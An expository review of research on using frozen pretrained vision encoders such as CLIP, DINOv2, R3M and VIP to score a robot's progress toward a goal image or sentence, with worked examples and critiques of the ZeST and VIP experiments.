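# Using frozen pretrained vision encoders to score progress toward a goal

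## How a frozen encoder turns a goal into a number

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Some are paired with a text encoder that does the same for sentences. Since the early 2020s, robotics researchers have used large vision encoders trained on internet photographs or video to measure how close a robot is to finishing a task. They encode a picture or description of the finished task, encode the robot's current camera image, and measure how similar the two lists are. The method needs no training on the task itself. Its weakness is that similarity to the finished state does not always increase as the robot makes progress.

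### The missing reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. For the task "shut the drawer", the obvious reward is a penalty proportional to how far the drawer sticks out. A programmer can read that distance from an internal variable in a simulator, but a real kitchen has no such variable. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewarding DINO* that dense rewards, which give a number at every step and not only on success, often depend on information that only a simulator has. Learning a reward from human ratings avoids this problem but requires many ratings.

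For the task of closing a drawer, the goal image can be a photograph of the drawer shut, which takes a few seconds to take. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) describe such an image as a simple and general way to specify a manipulation task. Writing a sentence (a text goal) takes even less effort, because nobody has to shut the drawer first for a photograph.

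Turning the goal photograph into a reward requires comparing it with the current camera image. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly, because moving the camera by a centimetre changes most pixels even though the drawer hasn't moved. Comparing the encoder's outputs for the two images is less sensitive to such changes.

### Encoders and embeddings

The list of numbers an encoder produces is called an embedding. In the largest DINOv2 model, described below, it has 1,536 entries. No single entry has an assigned meaning, but the distances between embeddings are informative because training places images with similar content near each other. Which images count as similar depends on the training.

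Most published work on goal scores relies on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built from an image encoder and a text encoder with a shared output space. They collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained both networks together. At each step they took a batch of 32,768 pairs and computed the similarity of every image with every caption, which makes over a billion combinations, only 32,768 of them real. Training pushes the similarity of the real pairs up and that of all the others down. This is contrastive training. The survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, writes the loss out. With $c_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, the part belonging to image $i$ is

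$$-\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(c_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. A matching term treats each caption the same way.

The loss for an image is small once its true caption scores clearly higher than the other 32,767 captions in the batch. For a photograph of a drawer, most of those other captions will be about things like dogs, weddings or car parts. Hardly any will describe the same drawer pulled out a little further, so training does little to make the embedding reflect that difference.

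Captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason for learning from images alone in *DINOv2*, and they trained their encoder on 142 million images. Their self-supervised method uses two networks, a student and a teacher. Both receive crops of the same image, and training pulls the student's output toward the teacher's. The student also receives images with some small squares masked out and has to match the teacher's output for the hidden squares. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. Filling in masked squares depends on details that captions rarely mention, such as the mug standing four centimetres from the table's edge.

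DINOv2 produces one embedding for the whole image and one for each small square. The per-square embeddings, or patch features, preserve information about where things are. DINOv2 was trained without captions and has no text encoder, so on its own it can only handle goals given as images. The encoder in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which learned by predicting missing parts of videos, has the same limitation. R3M and VIP, two encoders made for robotics, learned from video of people doing everyday tasks.

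Encoders and their training datasets have grown a good deal since CLIP. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter successor to the 1.1-billion-parameter DINOv2. They note that two recent caption-trained encoders, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, used more than 40 billion image-text pairs. Training methods have changed less. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) still describes contrastive training on noisy image-text pairs as the dominant approach.

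An encoder is *frozen* when its weights don't change while the agent learns or plans. The score is then a fixed function of the camera image, so the robot's experience can't correct it. *Zero-shot* means used on a task without training on any data from that task. For example, Radford and colleagues tested CLIP zero-shot on the ImageNet benchmark, where it classified each photograph by comparing it with the category names. It matched the accuracy of a standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples.

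Robotics papers differ in how strictly they use "zero-shot". *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a reward that involves no learning at all. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls its planning zero-shot, although it first trains a prediction network on recorded movements from the same environment. That training uses no reward, and the goal score comes from a frozen DINOv2.

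### From two embeddings to a score

Write $\phi(o)$ for the embedding of the current observation and $\phi(g)$ for that of the goal. Cosine similarity divides their dot product by their lengths:

$$S_{\cos}(o,g) = \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(g)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(g)\|}.$$

It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Rocamonde and colleagues use it to compare a camera image with a sentence. Ma and colleagues compare two images, and use the negative Euclidean distance:

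$$S_{\text{dist}}(o,g) = -\|\phi(o)-\phi(g)\|_2.$$

The score is 0 for a perfect match and falls as the vectors move apart. Zhou and colleagues instead square the distance, and *V-JEPA 2* adds up absolute differences over all the patch features. *Reward-Zero* (2026) compares a caption of the current scene with the goal sentence. Comparing text with text avoids the modality gap, which arises because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space.

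In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, the goal image shows a closed drawer with the robot's hand resting against it, and its embedding is (3, 4).

| Camera frame | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Negative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open, arm at rest | (4, 0) | 0.60 | −4.12 |
| Drawer half shut | (4, 3) | 0.96 | −1.41 |
| Drawer open, arm posed as in the goal image | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.99 | −0.71 |
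| Drawer shut | (3, 4) | 1.00 | 0 |

Both scores rise as the drawer closes. But both are lower for the half-shut drawer than for the open drawer with the arm in the right pose, because the arm dominates the embedding in these made-up numbers. In a real image, the arm may well take up more of the frame than the drawer does.

Here the two scores rank the frames in the same order, but they can disagree. An embedding of (6, 8) points in the goal's direction, so its cosine similarity is 1, but its distance from the goal is 5, farther than the starting frame's embedding. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 first removes the disagreement, because then $\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$ and a smaller distance always means a larger cosine.

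An agent can receive the score itself as its reward, or the change in the score:

$$R = S(\text{next frame}, \text{goal}) - S(\text{current frame}, \text{goal}).$$

With distances, moving the drawer from open to half-shut gives a reward of −1.41 − (−4.12) = 2.71, and shutting it the rest of the way gives another 1.41. The total, 4.12, is the distance at the start. The intermediate terms always cancel like this, so a robot gets no net reward for rocking the drawer back and forth.

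Ma and colleagues, who use this difference form, show how it relates to the plain score. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number a little below 1 by which the agent devalues later rewards. Then

$$R = (1-\gamma)\,S(\text{next}) + \big(\gamma\,S(\text{next}) - S(\text{current})\big).$$

The first term is the plain score, scaled down. The second is known in reinforcement learning as a shaping term, and a 1999 theorem shows that adding it does not change which policy is best under the plain score. The difference form can therefore make learning faster and steadier, but it cannot correct a bad $S$.

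### A reward for learning, a cost for planning

Rocamonde and colleagues use the goal score as the reward in standard reinforcement learning algorithms. As the simulated robot moves, their program stores the camera frames, passes them through CLIP in batches, and compares each frame's embedding with that of the task sentence, which it computes only once. Training produces a policy, a network that maps observations to actions. Klissarov and colleagues describe a modification that gives a reward only when the score exceeds a threshold, which reduces the noise from imperfect embeddings.

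The other use is planning, which needs no policy. A planner predicts where many action sequences would lead and acts on those with the best predicted goal scores. The predictions can come from a simulator, as in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, or from a world model, a network that predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. With a world model, the score is the distance between the predicted final embedding and the goal's embedding, which the planner tries to minimize.

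Most planners in this literature work by sampling. In the cross-entropy method, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, the planner draws random action sequences from a bell curve, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps the few that end nearest the goal. It then refits the bell curve to those few and draws again. After some rounds, the robot carries out the first action or first few actions, takes a new picture, and repeats the process. *Touch-JEPA* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, uses 400 candidates and 10 rounds, or 4,000 scored outcomes per decision, and keeps the best 10 candidates each round. MPPI (model-predictive path integral control), a related method, averages all the candidates, giving more weight to those with better scores. Ma and colleagues run it with 32 candidates per step by default.

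Since a world model is differentiable, one could instead follow the gradient of the cost. Zhou and colleagues tried this on a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, executing each plan without correction. Gradient descent succeeded in 28% of attempts and the cross-entropy method, which relies on sampling, in 86%. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) still uses the cross-entropy method, together with a fixed encoder and a distance to the goal embedding.

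### What the score has to get right

Neither use requires the score's absolute values to be correct, but a score with the wrong order misleads both the planner and the learner. The cross-entropy method uses only the order of the candidates, so doubling or squaring all the distances leaves the same ten on top. For reinforcement learning, Krack and colleagues cite a known result that multiplying every reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant, doesn't change the best policy. They therefore aim for their learned reward to order states as the true reward does. Order alone is not quite enough for reinforcement learning, though, because rescaling the reward nonlinearly can change how an agent weighs a quick partial success against a slow complete one.

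One can also measure how well the score orders states. Krack and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which is the share of state pairs that the score orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar rank correlation between the goal score and the actual distance of a robot's gripper from its goal pose, computed once on predicted embeddings and once on embeddings of recorded camera frames. For some competing methods, the correlation was weaker than Slot-JEPA's even on the recorded frames, so poor prediction alone could not explain their failures.

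An encoder may be able to tell a finished task from an unfinished one in a photograph without being able to rank the states in between. Rocamonde and colleagues found this with MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. When they plotted CLIP's score against the car's position in the default rendering, a plain line drawing, the score peaked in roughly the right place. But its shape leading up to the peak was poor for learning, and they could not train an agent with it. Training worked after they redrew the scene with realistic textures and added a correction based on a second sentence describing the neutral scene. They attribute the original failure to the line drawing being too unlike the photographs in CLIP's training data.

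The ranking has to hold on the states the agent will visit. A video of a person shutting a drawer contains only sensible states, and a score can rise smoothly throughout the video but be nearly arbitrary on other states. Krack and colleagues make this point about rewards learned from expert demonstrations, because a reinforcement learning agent's movements early in training may look nothing like an expert's.

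Later, the problem changes because the agent is choosing states by their score. In the drawer example, posing the arm without touching the drawer scores about 3.4, more than the 2.71 for shutting the drawer halfway. Moving from that pose to the half-shut drawer lowers the score by about 0.7, so an agent that looks only one step ahead stays put. A false positive reward is a high score for behaviour that does not achieve the goal. Reward hacking is raising the score without making progress on the task, and it involves no intent. A planner that compares thousands of outcomes and keeps the best-scoring ones will settle on a false positive if any candidate reaches one, which becomes more likely with more candidates.

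Ma and colleagues gave the planner MPPI more candidate action sequences at each step. The robot then succeeded more often when their own encoder, VIP, supplied the score, but its success rate often fell when the strongest of the other encoders did.

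## Picking goal frames in a simulated kitchen from photos, sketches and sentences

Earlier in 2022, before Ma and colleagues used goal scores to guide a planner's search, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) applied frozen encoders to an easier problem in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* They used the scores to find frames in recorded robot footage in which the robot had finished a task. Later sections cover newer work, but this study is still useful because it compared four kinds of goal on the same footage.

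Cui and colleagues object that having to do a task first to photograph the result defeats the purpose of having a robot. An internet photo of someone else's open microwave, a hand sketch or a sentence would be less work. They called their framework for testing such goals ZeST, short for zero-shot task specification.

### The footage and the encoders

The footage came from Franka Kitchen, a simulator in which a robot arm faces a stove, a microwave and some cabinets. Cui and colleagues describe five tasks: turning on the top or bottom burner knob, and opening the microwave, a hinged cabinet door or a sliding door. Their results have six columns, apparently because they count the left and right cabinet doors separately. They ran expert controllers and added varying amounts of random noise to the actions, so some attempts succeeded and others failed.

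Each goal was an image from the same simulated kitchen, an internet photo, a drawing or a sentence. The embeddings came from ResNet50, MoCo and CLIP. ResNet50 had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and MoCo had been trained on ImageNet by contrastive learning, without the labels. Of the three, only CLIP can take a sentence as a goal.

The main test ranks all the frames in the dataset by goal score, takes the top 25, and counts how many show the finished task. In the *narrow* version, the dataset contains attempts at only one task. The *diverse* version includes attempts at all of them, so a frame of an open cabinet can outscore a frame of an open microwave even when the goal is to open the microwave.

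### Comparing changes instead of pictures

A photo from the internet differs from the simulated kitchen in almost everything, including the lighting, the furniture and the camera angle. Cui and colleagues therefore considered two ways of computing the score. Let $o_0$ be the robot's first frame, $o_t$ its current frame, and $g$ the goal picture. The raw score is the ordinary goal score, $\text{sim}(\phi(o_t), \phi(g))$, where sim stands for either cosine similarity or a score based on Euclidean distance. The delta score needs one more picture, $g_0$, which shows the starting situation in the goal's own setting, such as a microwave from the internet with its door shut:

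$$S_{\text{delta}} = \text{sim}\big(\phi(o_t)-\phi(o_0),\ \phi(g)-\phi(g_0)\big).$$

If an embedding is roughly the sum of one part for the scene and one for the state of the microwave, then subtracting the embedding of the robot's first frame from that of its current frame removes the simulated kitchen. Subtracting the embedding of the shut microwave's photo from that of the open one removes the photographed kitchen in the same way. Both differences then represent the change in the microwave.

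Suppose each embedding has three numbers, which measure how much the picture looks like the simulator, how much it looks like a photograph, and how far the microwave is open. The robot's first frame is (6, 1, 0). The two internet photos are (1, 6, 0) with the door shut and (1, 6, 3) with it open, so the desired change is (0, 0, 3).

| Robot's frame | Embedding | Change since first frame | Raw cosine | Delta cosine |
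|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave ajar | (6, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Microwave open | (6, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Microwave shut, arm moved | (6, 3, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The raw score is highest for the frame with the shut microwave, because moving the arm happened to make the picture look a little more like a photograph. The delta score avoids this mistake, but it gives an ajar door the same score as an open one because cosine similarity ignores vector length. If the arm also moves in those two frames, adding (0, 2, 0) to each change, the delta cosines become 0.45 and 0.83. The score now rises as the door opens, but only because the door accounts for a larger share of the total change.

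Subtraction removes only what is the same in both pictures, so it doesn't remove the arm, which differs between them. Cui and colleagues found the scores sensitive to hidden objects, and write that one often has to remove the arm from the picture. The method also needs "opening" to shift the embedding in about the same direction in a simulator as in a photograph, and the encoders' training doesn't guarantee that.

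Any single photo also introduces noise, so Cui and colleagues averaged the scores from several goal photos, pairing each with the most similar starting photo. They had 50 samples available per task. More samples generally helped, but the number needed varied by task.

### How many of the top 25 frames were right

These are the average percentages of correct frames among the top 25, using delta features:

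| Goal | ResNet50, narrow | MoCo, narrow | CLIP, narrow | ResNet50, diverse | MoCo, diverse | CLIP, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-scene image | 77.7 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 35.3 | 33.3 | 77.3 |
| Internet photo | 29.9 | 43.3 | 60.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 |
| Sketch | 24.8 | 29.3 | 41.9 | 19.7 | 10.7 | 16.7 |
| Sentence | n/a | n/a | 9.8 | n/a | n/a | 0.0 |

Picking frames at random from the narrow datasets would be right 11.4% of the time. All three encoders did far better with images from the same scene. CLIP's accuracy fell by about a third with internet photos and by more than half with sketches.

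In the study's main result, CLIP scored 37% with internet photos on the diverse dataset, which Cui and colleagues describe as a nearly 14-fold improvement over random choice. That would put random choice a little under 3%, above ResNet50 (1%) and MoCo (0%) in the same test. In the published abstract, they call pretrained models "surprisingly effective" at specifying goals, which seems fair for same-scene images but generous for the rest.

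The averages also cover very uneven results. On the narrow datasets with internet photos, CLIP was right 92% of the time for the microwave but only 13% and 18% for the two burner knobs. A turned knob changes much less of the picture than an open door does. On the diverse dataset, CLIP's rates for the six columns were 0, 0, 4, 54, 64 and 100%. Its rate for the right cabinet door fell from 84% on the narrow dataset to 0% on the diverse one, where it also had to choose among frames from other tasks. The 25 frames picked for each column are presumably often near-identical and from a few attempts, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If so, the 37% average is closer to a summary of six outcomes than of 150 independent picks.

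Cui and colleagues also tried a variant called DGDD, which they describe only as the hardest setting. CLIP's rate on it was 15.1% with same-scene images and 7.6% with internet photos. They acknowledge that overall performance was not very good.

A related test required only the right kind of change, whatever the object. For example, a user might show a cabinet door opening and want the robot to open its microwave. CLIP reached 94% with same-scene images, 64% with internet photos and 52% with sketches. So the direction of "opening" carries over between scenes to some extent, at least for CLIP.

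### A measure that favours delta features

The top-25 rate says nothing about how the score treats the other frames. Cui and colleagues therefore used another measure, dataset total variation, which takes in the whole dataset $D$. With $S_i$ for the score of frame $i$, $I_i$ equal to 1 if the frame shows the finished task and 0 if not, and $\mu$ for the number of frames that do, it is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\left|\frac{I_i}{\mu}-\frac{S_i}{\sum_j S_j}\right|.$$

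Lower values are better. In the perfect case, the score would be divided equally among the frames that show the finished task, and the other frames would get zero. By this measure, delta features with cosine similarity worked best for picture goals, and delta features with Euclidean distance worked best for sentences. CLIP outperformed ResNet50 and MoCo for every kind of picture goal, and same-scene images worked better than internet photos and drawings.

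Adding a constant to every score changes the total variation but not the ranking. For example, if four frames score 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, and only the first shows the finished task, the ranking is perfect but the total variation is 0.37. Subtracting 0.90 from every score reduces it to 0. Raw similarities within one kitchen are likely to be high and close together, as in this example, because all the frames show the same kitchen. Some of the advantage of delta features may therefore come from removing that shared similarity rather than from ordering the frames better. Comparing top-25 rates for raw and delta features would settle this, but Cui and colleagues give those rates only for delta features.

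### Real video reverses the order of the encoders

CLIP lost its lead when Cui and colleagues repeated the test on Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of everyday actions filmed with handheld cameras. They took clips of people opening doors, drawers, boxes, fridges, laptops, washing machines and ovens, and used frames from real clips as goals. On the narrow datasets, ResNet50 and MoCo were both right about 90% of the time and CLIP 47%. On the diverse dataset, ResNet50 was right 49% of the time, MoCo 55% and CLIP 6%.

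Cui and colleagues attributed CLIP's good results in the kitchen to its training set, which is far larger than ImageNet's 15 million images. On real video, the encoders trained on less data did much better than CLIP, so training set size can't be the whole explanation. Cui and colleagues suggest training encoders on internet-scale video instead.

They name two more limits. The finished state has to look clearly different from the unfinished one, and a difference in position alone isn't enough, which rules out tasks like "Put the mug on the left side of the table." Tasks with several steps are also a problem. When they scored simulated furniture assembly against a picture of each subgoal, the curves were not clear enough to tell when the robot had reached one.

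### What became of sentences and sketches

With sentences as goals, CLIP did slightly worse than random choice on the narrow datasets and found no correct frames on the diverse one. In the test for the right kind of change, it averaged 18%, nearly all from one burner knob. Rocamonde and colleagues, who later trained a simulated humanoid with CLIP and a sentence, describe the ZeST results for language as limited success. For MountainCar, they corrected for the neutral scene by projecting the image embedding toward the line between the embeddings of the neutral sentence and the goal sentence.

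*Reward-Zero* is a more recent relative of the delta idea. Besides scoring captions, it includes a version that multiplies each camera frame's CLIP similarity to the goal sentence by 0.7, then subtracts 0.3 times the frame's similarity to the first frame. The robot gets credit for making the scene look different from how it started, and nobody has to supply a starting picture for the goal. In a test on frames from successful runs at 0, 33, 66 and 100% completion, the score rose from start to finish in all six runs, but on only 13 of the 18 steps between consecutive frames. Small objects gave weaker signals. In the peg-insertion task, the peg was about 7 pixels long in CLIP's input and fitted inside one of the squares the encoder divides the picture into.

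Researchers have since begun training on sketches. *RT-Sketch* (2024) trains a robot policy to take a hand-drawn sketch of the goal scene. A network that turns images into sketches produced the training data, which pairs sketches with robot movements. The policy performed about as well as ones that take sentences or goal images, and better when the scene contained distracting objects or the goal was ambiguous. In *Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), people draw the path the robot should take instead of the outcome. A trained network converts the drawing into a three-dimensional movement, which the robot carries out to collect its first demonstrations. This method reached about 96% of the performance of a baseline that learned from demonstrations given by remote control.

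### Learning from the scores

Finding a good frame in a fixed dataset is an easy test of a score. The noisy expert controllers had produced every frame before scoring began, and no agent was searching for frames that would fool the encoder. A false positive could do damage only if the footage already contained one. Even so, adding ordinary attempts at other tasks ruined CLIP's results for the right cabinet door.

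Cui and colleagues also used the goal score, computed from internet photos, as the reward in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded attempts without acting itself. They compared Decision Transformer with a behaviour cloning baseline. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy the recorded actions. Decision Transformer does the same but takes the reward that followed those actions as an extra input, so that users can later request high-reward behaviour. With goal photos selected for high similarity, Decision Transformer reached 90.77% of the expert's return. Behaviour cloning reached 80.67%, about the same as the average recorded attempt at 81.19%.

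Cui and colleagues' conclusion that the score is a reasonable stand-in for a reward is much less convincing in light of a later paper, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In it, Li, Misra and colleagues trained five offline methods on deliberately wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign flipped. On 15 simulated manipulation tasks, Decision Transformer did almost equally well whichever reward it got. Most of the recorded attempts in that experiment came from scripted controllers with noise added, much like the kitchen footage.

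Li and colleagues suggest that offline methods in general are robust to wrong rewards because they tend to stay close to recorded behaviour, which works well when most behaviour close to the recordings is good. The reward mattered more where the data covered more varied behaviour. They recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. Cui and colleagues report no such control, so their ten-point gain could come from the goal score or from Decision Transformer itself.

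The appendix describes one experiment in which agents did act on a reward derived from the scores. Cui and colleagues ranked whole attempts by their total goal score and trained a separate reward network on the ranking, with a method called T-REX. The best versions ordered pairs of partial attempts correctly 70 to 86% of the time, depending on the task and encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents that learned by trial and error from this network's rewards beat behaviour cloning on two of the five tasks. This is at least some evidence that the scores contain useful information, although the agents were maximising the network's output and not the goal score itself.

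In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) kept the delta features and used sentences as goals. They used the opposite instruction as the starting point, so for "close microwave" they subtracted the embedding of "open microwave". Over an expert's attempt at a simulated task, the score was very noisy and did not rise smoothly, and they judged that training an agent to maximise it was unlikely to give stable results. Instead, they used such scores to encourage varied behaviour early in training, then switched the agent to a hand-written reward computed from the simulator's true state.

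## Distance to a goal image in a kitchen simulator: VIP against R3M and CLIP

CLIP, MoCo and ResNet50 were trained on still images, so nothing in their training depended on the order of events. Video records that order. In a clip of someone shutting a drawer, for example, later frames usually show less of the drawer sticking out. In 2022, two groups trained encoders for robotics on such clips. One group built R3M to give robots a better visual input. The other, Ma and colleagues, built VIP so that the distance to a goal image could serve as a reward. They compared VIP with the other four encoders in the simulated kitchen that Cui and colleagues had used.

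### How R3M learns from video

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) trained its encoder on Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of video from body-worn cameras. The videos show everyday activities like cooking, and each clip comes with a sentence describing what the person does.

The first part of the training is time-contrastive. Take frames $i$, $j$ and $k$ from one clip, in that order, and a frame $x$ from another clip. With $D$ for the distance between two embeddings, the loss is

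$$-\log\frac{e^{-D(i,j)}}{e^{-D(i,j)}+e^{-D(i,k)}+e^{-D(i,x)}}.$$

The loss is small when frame $i$ is much closer to $j$ than to $k$ or $x$ in embedding space, so training gives similar embeddings to frames that are close in time.

A small extra network takes the embeddings of a clip's first frame and a later frame, plus a sentence, and scores how well the change between the frames matches the sentence. Training makes the score rise as the clip goes on and lowers it when the clip and sentence don't match. For the network to match a sentence about putting an apple on a plate, the embeddings have to contain information about the apple and the plate.

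Finally, a small penalty on the size of the embedding's entries pushes many of them toward zero. Nair and colleagues expected this sparsity to help robots that learn from few demonstrations, because these robots tend to drift into situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

Nair and colleagues tested R3M only as an input for behaviour cloning. Over 12 simulated tasks, robots using R3M succeeded 62% of the time, more than ten percentage points above the rates with CLIP and MoCo. Removing the sentences from R3M's training lowered its success rate by nine points, and removing the sparsity penalty lowered it by three. They left it to future work to test whether R3M could also supply a reward.

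### How VIP learns a distance to the goal

Ma and colleagues began with a reinforcement learning problem in which the goal is the last frame of a video clip, and the policy must reach it while staying close to what the people in the videos did. Nobody can solve it directly, because the videos don't record the people's actions as commands that a policy could learn to output.

However, many optimization problems have a second form, called the dual, with the same optimal value but different unknowns. Here, the dual's unknown is a value function, which gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect from a given frame onward. Switching to the dual removes the actions, so the data only needs to contain pairs of consecutive frames and a goal frame. This step assumes that an action always has the same outcome in the same situation.

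The reward in this imagined problem is −1 at every frame except the goal, where it is 0. A frame $K$ steps before the goal therefore has the value

$$-(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{K-1}),$$

which is a discounted count of the remaining steps. Ma and colleagues then set the value equal to the negative distance between the frame's embedding and the goal's. They need no separate value network, because learning the values now means moving the embeddings.

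Write $d_t$ for the distance from frame $t$ to the goal frame. If the distances count steps correctly, then $d_t = 1+\gamma d_{t+1}$, meaning one step plus the discounted distance from the next frame. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,d_0 + \log\Big(\text{mean of } e^{\,1+\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t}\Big).$$

The first term pulls the first frame toward the goal frame, and $\gamma = 0.98$ gives it a weight of 0.02. In the second term, the exponent measures how much closer frame $t$ is to the goal than it should be, given the next frame's position. Because of the exponential, the frames with the largest errors dominate the mean, and training pushes them away from the goal. Ma and colleagues average both terms over a batch of clips and add some frame pairs from unrelated clips to the second term.

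The formula above follows their pseudocode. In the paper's main text, the two distances in the exponent have the opposite signs, which would favour distances that grow toward the goal. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, noticed the mismatch and confirmed that the released code matches the pseudocode. They also proved that this loss has no lower bound. Suppose every distance in a clip of $N$ steps is $c$ times the correct count. Then the first term is $c(1-\gamma^N)$, the second is $1-c$, and their sum, $1-c\gamma^N$, keeps falling as $c$ grows. Scaling all the distances equally doesn't change the order of the frames, so this alone would not spoil a goal score. But training has no minimum to converge to, and Liu, Wen and colleagues call the loss difficult to optimize reliably.

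### Why the distance should fall, and how often it does

If the embedding distances correctly reflect the number of steps left, the distance to the goal is 31.8 at 50 steps before it, 9.1 at 10 steps before, and 1 at the frame just before it. Each step reduces the distance, by 0.37 at the start of those 50 steps and by 1 at the end. Ma and colleagues prove that if the embedding distance equals the optimal value, it falls at every step along an optimal path.

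R3M's time-contrastive loss does not guarantee this. It compares frames sampled from across a clip, which are rarely adjacent, so it barely penalises a small rise in distance from one frame to the next. VIP's loss compares each sampled frame with the next one. In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues used each loss to train a two-dimensional embedding on 100 demonstrations of opening a sliding door. On a held-out demonstration, the distance to the last frame fell smoothly with VIP's loss but had many local minima with the time-contrastive loss.

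The proof assumes a perfectly learned value and a person who takes the shortest route. People in Ego4D clips don't always do that, and VIP's training cuts the clips into shorter pieces and treats the last frame of each piece as a goal, even if the person hadn't just finished something. Distance is also symmetric, so it implies that breaking an egg takes as many steps as putting it back together. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to time-contrastive rewards in general and add that these rewards can be sensitive to a video's frame rate. Their network is trained to estimate what fraction of the way the current frame is from a first frame to a goal frame.

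To test smoothness on real recordings, Ma and colleagues counted "bumps", the steps at which the distance to the last frame rises. In their own videos of a robot doing tabletop tasks, the distance rose on 24% of steps with VIP, 32% with R3M, 37% with ResNet50, 38% with MoCo and 44% with CLIP. Most of VIP's changes were also small, with far fewer large jumps in either direction than R3M's. VIP had never trained on robots, so some of the smoothness it learned from videos of human hands carried over. Still, its score moved the wrong way on about a quarter of steps, even though each video showed a single task from start to finish.

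### Planning with the score

Ma and colleagues used 12 kitchen tasks, each filmed from three camera positions. In the easy version, the robot arm started near the object and had 50 steps. In the hard version, it started above the edge of the stove in every task and had 100 steps. The goal image was the last frame of a successful demonstration from the same camera, so it showed the same kitchen and the arm in its final pose. Goal images of this kind worked best in Cui and colleagues' tests. All five encoders used the same ResNet50 architecture, and VIP and R3M were trained on the same Ego4D subset of about 72,000 clips.

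At each step, the planner, MPPI, tried 32 sequences of 12 actions. The simulator computed the outcomes, so prediction errors did not affect planning. Adding up the changes in goal score along a sequence cancels the intermediate scores, so only the frame after the 12th action affected how sequences compared. A brief bump in the score along the way did no harm, and only an error in the final frame's score could mislead the planner.

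Each encoder had 108 runs per version, across three random seeds. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks, substantially more than any other encoder, and was the only one to make real progress on the hard version.

Ma and colleagues then gave the planner more candidate sequences per step, using VIP and the strongest of the other encoders, R3M and ResNet50. With VIP, the success rate rose steadily to 44%. With R3M and ResNet50, the robot often did worse than it had with fewer candidates.

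The VIP paper's explanation is that the other encoders' scores have many local optima unrelated to progress, and that a stronger planner exploits them. The paper calls this reward hacking. Measurements of the robot's position support this explanation. With VIP, the arm and the objects both moved closer to their positions in the goal image. With several of the other encoders, the arm on average ended up farther from its goal pose, although the planner chose actions to make the picture look more like the goal image.

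### What the planning test leaves open

"Local optima" could mean two things here. The planner may get stuck at a mediocre state because every alternative it tries scores lower, in which case a larger search should help or at worst change nothing. Or the highest scores may be false positives, which a larger search finds more often. Only the second explains why success would fall. Ma and colleagues report success at each search budget but not the goal scores the planner reached. If those scores rose while success fell, that would be clear evidence of false positives. If they didn't rise, the cause would be the planner or chance.

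The smaller changes could be due to chance. With 108 runs, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of about four points, and the runs aren't fully independent because they share 12 tasks. Chance is a less likely explanation for VIP's rise from about 30% to 44%, but that result doesn't show what would happen with a much larger search.

Ma and colleagues also tested two more encoders trained on Ego4D, a version of MoCo and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The masked autoencoder improved with a larger budget instead of declining, much as VIP did, though its success rate stayed far lower. It used a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't show whether the architecture or the training made the difference.

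The extra encoders do show that training on Ego4D doesn't by itself explain VIP's lead. Ma and colleagues also trained an encoder on a simpler loss, which squares the error in $d_t = 1+\gamma d_{t+1}$ and leaves out the term that pulls the embeddings of the first and last frames together. This encoder beat all the earlier ones in the easy version but did far worse than VIP in the hard version. Part of VIP's advantage seems to come from learning to count steps, and the rest from its particular loss.

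When Ma and colleagues used the embeddings only as input for behaviour cloning, R3M did slightly better than VIP, at 56% to 54%, and CLIP reached 44%. An embedding can therefore contain the information a robot needs to choose its actions even if its distances measure progress poorly.

### Online learning and hand-written rewards

A planner that looks 12 steps ahead can't explore much, so Ma and colleagues also trained policies by trial and error in the simulator, for up to a million steps on the hard tasks. Each encoder supplied both the policy's input and its reward. VIP reached about 40% success, well above the others. That figure uses the best success rate reached so far at each evaluation, so it would not fall if a policy later got worse.

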